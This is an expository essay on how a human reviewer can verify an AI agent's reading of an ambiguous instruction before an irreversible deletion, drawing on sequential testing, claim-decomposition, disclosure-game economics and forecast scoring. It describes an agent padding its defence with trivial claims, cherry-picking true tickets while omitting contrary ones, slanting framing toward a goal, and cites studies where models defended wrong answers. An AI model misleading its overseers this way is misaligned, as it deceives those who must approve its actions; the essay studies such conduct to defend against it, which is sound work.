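To prove that false acceptance stays at or below δ, suppose the claim is false. Each check then passes with probability at most q. A pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/q, and a failure sets it to zero. Since q × 1/q = 1, the value doesn't rise on average from one check to the next. It started at 1, so its average never exceeds 1. Because the value can't go below zero, it can reach 20 in at most one run out of twenty; otherwise those runs alone would raise the average above 1. Ville's inequality extends this to the whole sequence of checks, so the reviewer can stop at any point without weakening the guarantee.

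This guarantee holds even if the interpreter has unlimited ability and tailors each answer to everything that has happened so far. The reviewer's draw determines which account is checked, and the login log determines whether it passes. If one account in ten on the list was recently active, nothing the interpreter says can make the reviewer less likely to draw one of them.

The reviewer can also follow up on suspicious answers, as long as some share of the questions remains random and the interpreter can't tell which ones. Zhang and colleagues then base q on the random share alone, since the follow-up questions might catch nothing.

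### How many draws it takes

For the 2,000 accounts, the number of draws depends on how many recently active accounts the colleague would tolerate on the list. Suppose the claim counts as false if at least 10% of the accounts were recently active. If it is false, a single draw misses those accounts with probability at most 0.9, so q = 0.9. The evidence value is about 19.1 after 28 passed draws and about 21.2 after 29, so 29 are enough.

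That assumes the colleague never misreads the log. Let q₀ be the bound for a perfect reviewer, and c the lowest probability that the actual reviewer carries out a check correctly. A check is sure to catch a false claim only if the draw lands on a bad account, which has probability at least 1 − q₀, and the reviewer then makes the comparison correctly, which has probability at least c. The bound for the actual reviewer is therefore

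q = 1 − c(1 − q₀)

If the colleague checks correctly 90% of the time, q rises from 0.9 to 0.91 and the number of draws from 29 to 32.

Mistakes add only three draws, but they can also cause a right claim to be rejected, because one failed check is enough for rejection. Zhang and colleagues guarantee only that a right claim is accepted with a probability of at least the product of the chances that each step goes well. Even if the agent always supplies the correct record, 32 checks at 90% reliability give a guarantee of 0.9³², or about 3%. This worst case assumes that every mistake turns a pass into a failure. With 99% reliability, the colleague again needs 29 draws, and the guarantee rises to about 75%. The colleague could recheck any mismatch before rejecting the claim, but the recheck then becomes part of the check and affects its reliability.

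Rarer errors take many more draws. If a false claim means that at least 1% of the accounts are wrong, the colleague needs 299 passed draws. If it means a single wrong account, each draw has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it, and the colleague needs 5,990 passed draws, about three times as many as checking every account once. Part of the excess comes from repeated draws, but even without repeats it would take 1,900. Zhang and colleagues find the same in their own example, where a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time needs 332 passed draws, or 1,663 if only one question in five is random.

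So random draws usually catch widespread errors but often miss isolated ones. If 20 of the 2,000 accounts were active, the agent's claim would be false, but it would still pass 29 draws about 75% of the time. When deletion can't be undone, 20 wrongly deleted accounts may be too many. Here the colleague can instead run a database query that compares all 2,000 accounts with the login log in seconds. Sampling makes more sense if "active" includes customers who phone or send letters, because a person would have to read those records.

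Checking the claim limits the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a wrong claim is accepted. If right claims almost always pass, acceptance at δ = 0.05 has a ratio of nearly 20 or better, compared with about 1.06 for being convinced by the more skilled agent. This applies only to the sub-claim about logins, and the ratio for the whole reading still depends on the residual step.

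Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one large one. In a worked example, a reviewer can either redo a long matrix calculation or run five small random tests, each of which catches a wrong result at least half the time. They assume the reviewer would do the full calculation correctly 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong result. The five small tests lower that maximum to 3.3%, but they also lower the minimum chance of accepting a right result from 93.8% to 91.1%. The advantage depends entirely on the small tests being much easier to do, and the paper assumes rather than measures how much easier they are.

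The value of c is the hardest input to justify, because it has to hold whatever the interpreter does. An agent could answer truthfully but bury the login date in a long paragraph where a tired colleague might misread it, so a success rate averaged over many reviewers doesn't establish c. But the protocol lets the reviewer fix the format and maximum length of every answer in advance. For example, the colleague could accept only an account number and a line from the log.

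### Simulations without people

In the paper's simulations, one language model answers a question and a second challenges the answer, then accepts or rejects it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice items in Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio.

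| Questions | Answering model and checking model | Accepted if right | Accepted if wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |

The 12 is rough, since it rests on two wrong answers accepted out of 45. In the two Sonnet and Haiku rows, acceptance was decent evidence that an answer was right on the easier questions but slight evidence that it was wrong on the harder ones, though the difference on the harder ones may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the checking model may have lacked the knowledge to test difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

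They also told Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer on purpose. Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could easily be chance.

The simulations involved no humans, so they give no estimate of c for a person like the manager's colleague. They also don't test the theorem, because the checking model didn't draw random requirements or keep an evidence value. It could ask any question and accepted once the answers seemed satisfactory, which is closer to being persuaded than to following the protocol.

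### Padding the list

A reviewer who counts how many sub-claims are true, without considering which ones matter, rewards an interpreter for adding easy ones. The agent could defend its reading with fifteen claims, including that the company has customers, that some accounts are older than others and that the audit is on Friday. If the only false claim is that the manager meant unused accounts, the defence still scores 93%.

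Researchers score the factual accuracy of long texts by splitting them into sub-claims and reporting the share that a trusted source supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that a model can easily inflate this score. A small model's ordinary biographies of real people scored 54.0%. Versions of the same model trained to fill the biographies with trivial statements or repetition scored 83.0% and 78.0% respectively. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, reached 82.2% by stating the obvious.

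Their remedy filters the list before anyone checks it. It drops any sub-claim that another implies, and weights the rest by how surprising they would be to a reader who knew only the obvious facts. The weight is −log P(sub-claim | obvious facts), so a near-certainty such as "he is a person" gets almost no weight. With the filter, the trivial biographies fell to 36.2% and the repetitive ones to 21.9%, while the ordinary ones changed little, to 49.6%. GPT-2's trivia scored under 1%.

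A surprising claim can still be unimportant. The agent could list the exact storage size of every account, which would be informative and true but irrelevant. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, therefore had a model label each sub-claim by how much it matters to the question, regardless of whether it is true. They took long answers to questions with one correct answer, such as how many planets there are, and falsified the key fact. The ordinary score fell only from 82.58% to 76.63%, while the score for the *vital* sub-claims alone fell from 72.81% to 48.73%.

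A stricter rule that flags an answer if any vital sub-claim is wrong caught 89.53% of the falsified answers. It also flagged 45.03% of the unaltered ones, some of which may have contained real errors. On open-ended questions the labels made little difference, because it was unclear which fact was most important. Removing the key fact instead of falsifying it left both scores almost unchanged, because checking the claims in an answer can't detect missing ones.

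Wanner and colleagues leave open how to set the weights. For an instruction, a fairly natural answer is to treat a sub-claim as vital if the reading fails without it. The colleague should decide which sub-claims are vital and shouldn't average them with the rest. If "by 'inactive' she means unused" is false, the reading fails even if fourteen statements about the database are true.

Padding can also weaken random checks if the interpreter helps write the list. Suppose a reading has 20 real requirements, one of which is false. Each draw has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the false one, and 59 passed draws are enough at δ = 0.05. If the interpreter adds 80 trivial requirements, the chance drops to 1 in 100, and a reviewer who still stops at 59 draws will accept the false reading about 55% of the time. Recalculating for 100 requirements restores the guarantee but raises the number of draws to 299.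 In the scheduling example, the organiser prevents this by writing the list before the dialogue begins.

The way someone splits a text can change the result even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that two models may divide the same text into different numbers of sub-claims and so give it different scores. A model may also correct a mistake while splitting without flagging it, so that the sub-claim is true although the original sentence was false. Huang proposes measuring whether the sub-claims together cover the original, whether the original supports each of them, and whether they repeat one another. The colleague can check these roughly by hand. If the agent argues that the policy *defines* inactivity as twelve months without a login, but the list of sub-claims includes only that the policy *mentions* twelve months, the check will pass without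 testing the agent's claim.

### When no record settles what the principal meant

The main objection is that the login log doesn't record what the manager meant. Zhang and colleagues restrict their theorems to statements with a definite truth value, which excludes finding out people's preferences and settling contested judgements. They add that their guarantees cover a claim only as the reviewer has formalised it. A colleague could correctly confirm that 2,000 accounts have had no recent login and still have checked the wrong claim.

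The objection is weakest under ordinary meaning, which a survey of readers can largely settle. Under the other two standards, records offer only clues.

Clues also can't always be judged separately. The timing of the manager's message, its tone and the people she copied in might together make her meaning obvious, even though none of them would show much alone. Ought had this problem with the film reviews, where a critic can convey approval over a whole paragraph without stating it in any one sentence. The judges wrongly rejected twelve true claims, and ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of those rejections. A reviewer who insists that every sub-claim pass will therefore reject some correct readings. That seems acceptable before an irreversible deletion, but it would be a nuisance if the agent were only drafting an email.

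The objection is much stronger against confirming a reading than against refuting one, because showing that a single sub-claim is false can be enough to refute a reading. If the log shows that 300 of the accounts had logins last week, the colleague can tell that the reading as written is wrong without a theory of what the manager had in mind. A message she sent on Monday asking the team to keep all customer records until after the audit would also refute it.

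When none of the claims fails its check, the colleague has at least reduced a page of argument to one question, whether the manager meant unused accounts or closed ones. The agent may argue that point as well as it argued the rest, but the colleague can ask the manager in one neutral sentence and check the reading against her answer. If she can't answer before Friday, that question remains untested, and the colleague has good reason to refuse the deletion, however convincing the agent's case.

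## How a selection of true claims can mislead

Suppose the manager is away until Friday, so the agent looks for evidence of what she usually means. It searches the company's ticket system, where staff file their requests, and cites three tickets in which she wrote "clear out" and wanted things deleted. The colleague opens all three and finds that the agent described them correctly. But she also used the phrase in five other tickets, and in those she wanted things archived. The agent read those five and left them out.

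Checking the agent's claims one by one won't reveal that the selection is misleading, because every claim is true. The three tickets show that the manager has used "clear out" to mean "delete" at least three times. But the colleague needs to know what she *usually* means by it, and the full record suggests that she usually doesn't mean "delete".

### What three chosen tickets are worth

The three tickets' value as evidence depends on who chose them. Suppose the colleague had drawn three of the eight tickets at random. All three would be certain to mean delete if all eight did. If only three of the eight did, the chance of drawing those three would be 1 in 56, because there are 56 ways to pick three tickets from eight. Drawing three delete tickets would therefore have been strong evidence that all eight meant delete, with a likelihood ratio of 56. An agent that picks the tickets itself can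 present three delete tickets in either case, so the ratio falls to 1.

*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives a similar example about an election with ten voters. Someone who knows all ten voters' views tells you that three support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you would probably take the three as typical and expect A to win. But if the speaker wants you to believe A will win, true or not, the same statement is weak evidence, because you will suspect that the speaker picked out three supporters.

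An agent may have an honest reason for omitting evidence. For example, it may have cited only the three delete tickets because they concerned accounts, while the five archive tickets all concerned invoices. But the colleague can assess that reason only if the agent lists the five archive tickets and explains why it set them aside.

Replacing the colleague with a weaker model wouldn't remove the problem. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that accurate fragments of information could lead most of the 14 models they tested to accept conclusions the fragments didn't establish. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Facade of Truth* that fabricated evidence also raised models' belief in false claims, by 93% on average. Checking evidence against sources that the interpreter doesn't control helps against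 fabrication, but much less against accurate fragments.

### How a goal changes the presentation of fixed facts

Omission is only one way to mislead with true statements. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measures several others by holding the facts constant and changing only the model's goal. It uses 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance. Each scenario comes with six facts that count as true within it, three in favour of what an institution wants and three against. The model sees the facts unlabelled and in shuffled order.

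Each model then writes two short summaries to support the decision. For one, the researchers give it neutral instructions to use only the facts provided. For the other, they give it a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to join the plan. They never instruct it to mislead anyone. They compare the two summaries on five measures, across 12 models and settings. In the table, a positive number means that the goal shifted the summary in the institution's favour or, for specificity, led it to leave out more numbers.

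| Distortion | What the measure tracks | Change, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts | −0.004 to 0.031 |
| Emphasis | Share of the text about favourable facts, minus share about adverse ones | −0.028 to 0.146 |
| Ordering | How often a favourable fact comes before an adverse one | 0.035 to 0.171 |
| Specificity | Share of the original numbers that the summary drops | −0.005 to 0.039 |
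| Framing | Wording of each fact, from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (for it) | 0.146 to 0.305 |

Framing changed most, with an average shift of 0.202, equivalent to about one in five mentions of a fact changing from neutral wording to wording that favours the goal. In one summary, a maximum annual cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a plan that covered outside doctors only in listed emergencies became an "emergency safety net". Ordering shifted by 0.106 on average, so favourable facts came first about 11 percentage points more often. The framing shift was statistically significant for all 12 models, the ordering shift for 11 and the emphasis shift for seven.

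The models rarely left facts out. Under neutral instructions, they included 99.60% of adverse facts and 99.31% of favourable ones. When given a goal, they included 98.52% of adverse facts and 98.85% of favourable ones. A reviewer who checked only that every statement was true and all six facts were present would have passed 93% of the goal-directed summaries, including many with slanted wording.

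JANUS doesn't show that models seldom omit evidence, because its six short facts fit easily into a summary. An agent defending a reading of an instruction has to choose from a long record and can't include everything, and JANUS doesn't test that situation.

Larger models and those that reason before answering were not consistently more neutral. The subject of the scenario mattered more. Most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios, while workplace, media and finance scenarios were among the worst. The agent's defence of its reading resembles both legal and workplace scenarios, because it is a quasi-legal argument about an office task.

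A small model scored the framing and agreed with the researchers' own scores in 79 of 100 cases. The researchers also had two people compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. In the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, they picked out the goal-directed summary as more favourable than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgements, compared with 14% in the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. This is a small test on extreme cases, but it suggests that the scores track something readers can notice when they have the complete evidence, which the manager's colleague doesn't have.

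### What a reader can infer from silence

Economists have studied the colleague's position since the early 1980s, in models where a sender can hide evidence but can't forge it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a single interested party may be enough to bring out all the relevant information, without competing sources, if the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows which facts matter and what that party wants.

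To see why such results hold, suppose the colleague knows that the agent has read all eight tickets. The colleague considers every number of delete tickets from zero to eight equally likely. The agent is trying to convince the colleague that the number is high, and it can either show all the tickets or say nothing.

1. If the colleague took silence to mean an average record, the estimate would be four. An agent with five or more delete tickets would do better by showing them.
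2. Only agents with zero to four would then stay silent, so the colleague's estimate would drop to two. Agents with three or four would now prefer to show their records.
3. The estimate would drop to one, and an agent with two would speak up. It would then drop to one half, and an agent with one would speak up as well.

An agent with even one delete ticket has something to gain by showing its record, so the colleague should treat silence as a sign that it has none. This reasoning is known as *unravelling*. It also applies to partial disclosure, so a colleague who knows about eight tickets and sees three should assume that the other five went against the agent.

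Unravelling fails most seriously when the reader doesn't know what evidence exists. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), this is the common theme of several models in which the amount of evidence is uncertain and a sender can't prove that it has no more. The economist Dye published the best-known of them in 1985, and a simple version shows how quickly the inference weakens. Suppose there is an even chance that contrary tickets exist, and a probability *s* that the agent searched the whole ticket history. An agent that searched and found nothing contrary attaches the search result. An agent that found contrary tickets keeps quiet about them, and an agent that never searched has nothing to report. When the agent is silent, the probability that contrary tickets exist is

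0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5(1 − s)) = 1 ÷ (2 − s)

If the colleague is sure that the agent searched, s is 1 and the probability is also 1. With s at 0.5, the probability is about 0.67. With s at 0.1, it is about 0.53, hardly more than the 0.50 the colleague started with, because the agent probably didn't search and so would be silent either way.

*Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) proves that, in the equilibrium that is best for the reader, a reader who expects the sender to have more evidence responds less favourably to every message. A sender therefore always prefers to seem to have less evidence, whatever it actually has. Rappoport connects this to a finding that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

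An agent gains in the same way if the colleague thinks it made only a quick search. Access logs can remove that advantage. If they show that the agent opened all eight tickets, the colleague can rule out that it cited only three because it hadn't seen the others.

Disclosure can also be costly. According to the older literature, as summarised in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), senders then withhold evidence that falls below some threshold, so a receiver can no longer infer the worst from silence. A cap on the length of the agent's defence has a similar effect. It helps against an arguer that wins by making many claims, but it also gives the agent an excuse for leaving out the five tickets. The colleague could exempt contrary evidence from the cap.

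Another problem is that the colleague can only approve or refuse. In the unravelling argument, an agent with a better record shows it because a higher estimate always benefits the agent. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies cases where the reader has only a few possible actions, which can let the sender withhold information. Suppose the colleague approves deletion whenever the expected number of delete tickets is at least five, and every agent with three or more shows exactly three. The true number is then anywhere from three to eight, with an average of 5.5, so the colleague approves. An agent with eight delete tickets has no reason to show the rest, because showing three is enough for approval. As a result, agents with only three or four get approval too.

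An agent that mostly wants to help can still do a lot of damage. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) finds that when a sender wants to inform as well as persuade, even a small desire to persuade can make its messages much less accurate unless it can commit in advance to how it will choose them. According to Milgrom and Roberts, an unsophisticated or poorly informed reader can't generally rely on competition among sources, though sharply opposed sources can make up for some of what the reader lacks. This is part of the case for cross-examination.

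### Why accepting less evidence can work better

A listener who can't make a speaker disclose everything can still choose which evidence to accept. Glazer and Rubinstein work through an example with five independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false. The speaker's claim is right if at least three of the facts are true. The speaker knows all five, wants the listener to accept the claim whether or not it is right, and can show at most two true facts. The claim is right in 16 of the 32 equally likely combinations.

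A listener could accept the claim whenever the speaker shows any two true facts. This listener would never reject a correct claim, since a speaker with three true facts can always show two. But the listener would also wrongly accept the claim in all ten combinations with exactly two true facts.

The listener does better by dividing the facts into the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and accepting the claim only if the speaker shows two true facts from the same group. If three or more facts are true, at least two are in the same group, so the listener still accepts every right claim. If exactly two are true, only four of the ten possible pairs are in the same group: {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. In the other six, the speaker has one true fact from each group and can't persuade the listener.

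| Pairs the listener accepts | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims rejected | Errors in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two true facts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two neighbours: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} or {4, 5} | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two from the same group: {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5} | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The neighbours rule rejects one right claim, the one where only facts 1, 3 and 5 are true.

Restricting the evidence helps because a speaker with a right claim has more true facts than it needs. If the listener won't accept one pair, the speaker can offer another. A speaker with exactly two true facts has only one pair and loses if the listener rules it out. The listener still accepts a right claim with probability 1, but the probability of accepting a wrong one falls from 10 in 16 to 4 in 16. This raises the likelihood ratio from 1.6 to 4, and the listener still checks only two facts.

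No rule makes fewer than four errors. If the listener accepts a pair of facts as proof, they will accept one wrong claim, the one where only those two facts are true. Each pair also lets a speaker prove at most three of the ten right claims that have exactly three true facts. With three acceptable pairs, speakers can therefore prove at most nine of those ten, so the listener rejects at least one right claim and accepts three wrong ones. With four pairs, the listener accepts four wrong claims. Accepting a single fact as proof would cause at least five errors. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that the listener gains nothing by deciding at random whether to accept a given pair.

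The same idea works for the tickets if the colleague has time to read only three. Suppose deletion counts as the manager's usual meaning if at least five of the eight tickets meant delete, and each ticket is equally likely to mean delete or not, independently of the others. If the colleague accepts any three delete tickets, the agent can win when deletion is not the usual meaning in 126 of the 256 possible combinations. If the colleague splits the tickets by date into the four oldest and the four newest, and requires all three to come from the same half, this falls to 42 combinations. An agent with five or more delete tickets can always meet the requirement, since at least three must be in one half. An agent with exactly three can meet it in 8 of the 56 possible arrangements.

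The colleague has to fix the groups before the agent chooses its tickets, or the agent could suggest a division that puts its three tickets together. The method also needs a known number of roughly comparable facts. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023) find that a receiver who knows neither what the sender wants nor what evidence the sender could supply does best to commit to a quota on how often to make each decision. Such a quota is one of the other criteria a reviewer can fix in advance.

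### Taking the choice away from the interpreter

The most direct remedy is for the reviewer to draw the sample. The colleague searches the ticket system for "clear out" and opens tickets at random. Earlier, random draws tested a fixed list for errors, but here they estimate how the manager uses a phrase. With eight tickets, the colleague can read them all. If there were 80, of which 30 meant delete and 50 meant archive, the agent could still find dozens of examples for its side, but five tickets drawn at random would all mean delete only 0.6% of the time.

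A small random sample can still mislead, but the agent can't influence when that happens. Delete tickets make up less than half of the 80, but they would be the majority in about 27% of samples of five and 13% of samples of 15.

The colleague can save reading time by having the agent commit to its claims first. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the speaker knows two facts, and the listener chooses which one to check and can check no more than that. In a later paper, they explain that choosing at random helps the listener verify what the speaker says, because it draws out more information than the listener checks. Suppose the colleague takes the list of eight tickets from the system and asks the agent to state what "clear out" meant in each. If the agent labels all eight as deletions, opening two tickets at random will expose a false label 25 times in 28.

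All this depends on a list that the agent didn't compile. The search terms matter too, since the manager may have written "clean up" or "get rid of" in other tickets. If the agent proposes the terms after looking at the results, it is choosing the evidence again. The colleague should pick the terms before seeing any results, and accept that the search will miss some relevant tickets.

Alternatively, the colleague can require the agent to submit the strongest evidence against its own reading. This takes little time to read and makes an omission easier to prove. An agent that only has to support its reading can cite three tickets and leave out five others without breaking a rule. To leave them out under this requirement, it would have to state that it found no ticket in which "clear out" meant archive, and any one of the five would prove that statement false.

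The weakness is that the agent decides which contrary evidence is strongest. It could submit an ambiguous ticket from years ago and hold back the clear ones from last month. It could also soften the evidence in the same sentence that presents it. One goal-directed summary in JANUS kept the drawbacks of a new type of packaging but put them under a heading about challenges and mitigation. An opponent that searches the record for itself would be harder to satisfy. The colleague also shouldn't reject a reading just because some contrary evidence exists, since many correct readings have some evidence against them.

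Instructing a model to be even-handed helps somewhat. Giannouris and colleagues kept the institutional goal but told two small models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any. The framing shift fell from 0.185 to 0.065 in one model and from 0.234 to 0.087 in the other. Such an instruction is easy to add, but the reviewer can't assume that an agent that has learned to seek approval will follow it.

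Whole records guard against slanted wording and order more reliably, because the agent doesn't write them. An agent might quote "clear out the old supplier files" from a ticket and leave out the next line, an instruction to send a copy to the archive. The agent can't cut that line if it supplies only ticket numbers and the colleague opens the originals. If the colleague reads the tickets before the agent's defence, the agent also can't choose which facts the colleague sees first.

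Reading the records takes time, and an agent can exploit that by referring the colleague to 400 pages when only one paragraph matters. Some records will also contain customers' details that the colleague has no right to see. For the tickets, a simple script could list every use of the phrase in date order, with the full request and what happened to the items afterwards. The colleague could read eight entries in a few minutes.

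## Asking for predictions and scoring them later

In "The Path of the Law" (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a prediction of what the courts will do. He argued that people consult lawyers to learn when a court will act against them, and that a statement of their legal duties is useful as a forecast of when it will. A judge can't decide a case by predicting her own ruling, but Holmes's idea suggests a way to test someone else's interpretation, by asking what it predicts and later checking whether that happened.

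A prediction also prevents the kind of selection that misled the colleague about the tickets, because the agent can't choose among answers the manager hasn't given yet.

### What a reading predicts

The *resolution* of a prediction is the later event or answer that settles whether it was right. Which resolution to use depends on the standard of correctness.

The obvious way to settle what the manager meant is to use her own answer. When she returns, the colleague plans to ask her what she wanted done with the accounts, offering the three rival readings in neutral words, along with "something else". Before anyone asks her, the agent gives a probability for each option.

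To test a claim about ordinary meaning, the colleague could have the agent predict what share of 200 office workers will choose deletion, then show them the manager's sentence. For a contract or a published rule, the colleague may be able to score the prediction against a later ruling by a court or, inside a company, by its data protection officer.

As with sub-claims, a prediction helps the colleague choose between readings only if the rivals predict something different.

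### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by stating the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In its simplest form it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

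Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.9 that the manager will answer "delete", and a rival model gives 0.4. She answers "archive", so the outcome o is 0. The agent scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the rival scores 0.4² = 0.16. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

To see why the rule is proper, suppose the agent believes the probability is q but states p. Its expected score is

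q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent's statement affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it exaggerates to 0.9.

A scoring rule can look reasonable without being proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the reported probability p and the outcome (1 or 0), an agent that believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Training on that rule would teach the agent to claim certainty whenever it thought one outcome was more likely.

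Even a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the score affects the agent's training or what the company lets it do. Otherwise, the score is just a measurement, though still checkable evidence.

### How many cases it takes

The manager's one answer doesn't show that the rival is the better forecaster. Suppose both are *well calibrated*, meaning that events they give a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The agent would then score 0.81 on one in ten of its 0.9 forecasts, but its average over all of them would be 0.09. The rival's average on its 0.4 forecasts would be 0.24, so the agent could be much better informed and still score worse on this one forecast.

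Suppose the colleague wants to know whether the agent picks the manager's actual answer 80% of the time or only 60%. The test should credit a 60% agent by mistake at most 5% of the time and should recognise an 80% agent 80% of the time. With the usual normal approximation, the number of cases needed is

n = [(1.645√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 32.6

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, for the 5% and 80% requirements. The colleague therefore needs about 33 cases and should require at least 25 correct predictions. An agent with 60% accuracy would reach that threshold about 4% of the time.

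Smaller differences take many more cases to detect. The agent's past readings were right 70% of the time, and telling 80% accuracy from 70% takes 119 cases. These numbers assume that the cases are independent. If ten of the 33 cases depend on what the manager means by "clear out", those ten provide much less information than ten unrelated instructions.

### Surveys of readers

American courts have for decades used surveys to settle some questions of meaning in trademark and unfair competition law. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, propose extending the practice to contracts, mainly consumer contracts. A court would put the disputed wording to a large representative sample and adopt the meaning that a majority supports. They try this on five real cases that courts had struggled with. They also use surveys to find out which changes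 to a contract would have made the intended meaning clearer. A company could use surveys in the same way to improve the wording of a standing instruction before giving it to its agents.

A reviewer who feels sure how other people would read a phrase may still need a survey, because that feeling is unreliable. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, gave laypeople insurance disputes that courts had decided inconsistently. The participants disagreed about what the policies meant, yet tended to think most people shared their reading. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, found the same bias in a large replication. Disagreement varied a good deal between clauses, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. The manager's colleague may also be wrong to think that everyone takes "inactive"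 to mean "unused".

Surveys need enough respondents to distinguish a majority from an even split. Waldon and colleagues collected about 30 answers per scenario. If 60% of 30 people choose deletion, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so most of the population could still prefer archiving. With 400 people, the margin is about five points.

Asking the agent to predict the share of readers who will choose each option is better than asking only which option will win. A 95% majority for deletion and a 55% majority would both count as "delete" under a majority rule, but the 55% majority suggests that the wording is ambiguous.

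### Whether models can stand in for readers

Surveys cost money, so a company may want to ask a language model how ordinary people would read the sentence. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting from the bench* with 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They asked each model in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss in 138 insurance scenarios for which Waldon and colleagues had collected human answers.

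GPT-4 did best, matching the human majority 83% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" was fitted to the same human answers it was meant to predict. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time. Some of GPT-4's errors were large. In one scenario, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

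The models' verdicts also depended on how the researchers worded the question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one of the nine wordings produced a different verdict from the others. Some wordings were awkward even for people, such as asking whether the model disagrees that someone is *not* covered. GPT-4 was steadier than most, giving the same verdict for at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the answer rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want.

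These are old models, and most had received little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues mention a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, was fairly robust to changes in wording but still didn't fully match human judgments.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the wider evidence, arguing that models can accurately simulate people's answers to legal tasks. It criticises an earlier sceptical study for reporting how much the models' answers varied but not how often the final verdict changed. However, Purushothama and colleagues counted changed verdicts and found many.

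Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* measures how well courts' claims about plain meaning match the views of ordinary and expert readers. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items, and that he concluded models can track the consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues object that a judge shouldn't rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time. The two positions are compatible, since a model could predict lay readers better than a court does and still be too inaccurate to settle a dispute.

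Models may also understate how much people disagree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models tended to align with people, but the models' answers were more uniform and appeared to favour governments and corporations. If readers split 60 to 40 over "inactive", a panel of models might be nearly unanimous. The company can reasonably use a model to forecast a survey, but it needs to run a real survey at least occasionally to score the forecasts.

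### Forecasting a court

In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), Ruger, Kim and colleagues tested Holmes's idea fairly directly by predicting the outcome of every case argued before the U.S. Supreme Court in its 2002 term. The same team gave the details in a companion article, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004).

One set of predictions came from a statistical model built on the 628 cases the same nine justices had already decided. It used six facts about each new case, such as which appeals court it came from, its subject area and what kind of party brought the appeal. The other set came from 83 legal experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a justice. The experts predicted cases in their own fields and could consult whatever they liked. The researchers posted all the predictions online before oral argument.

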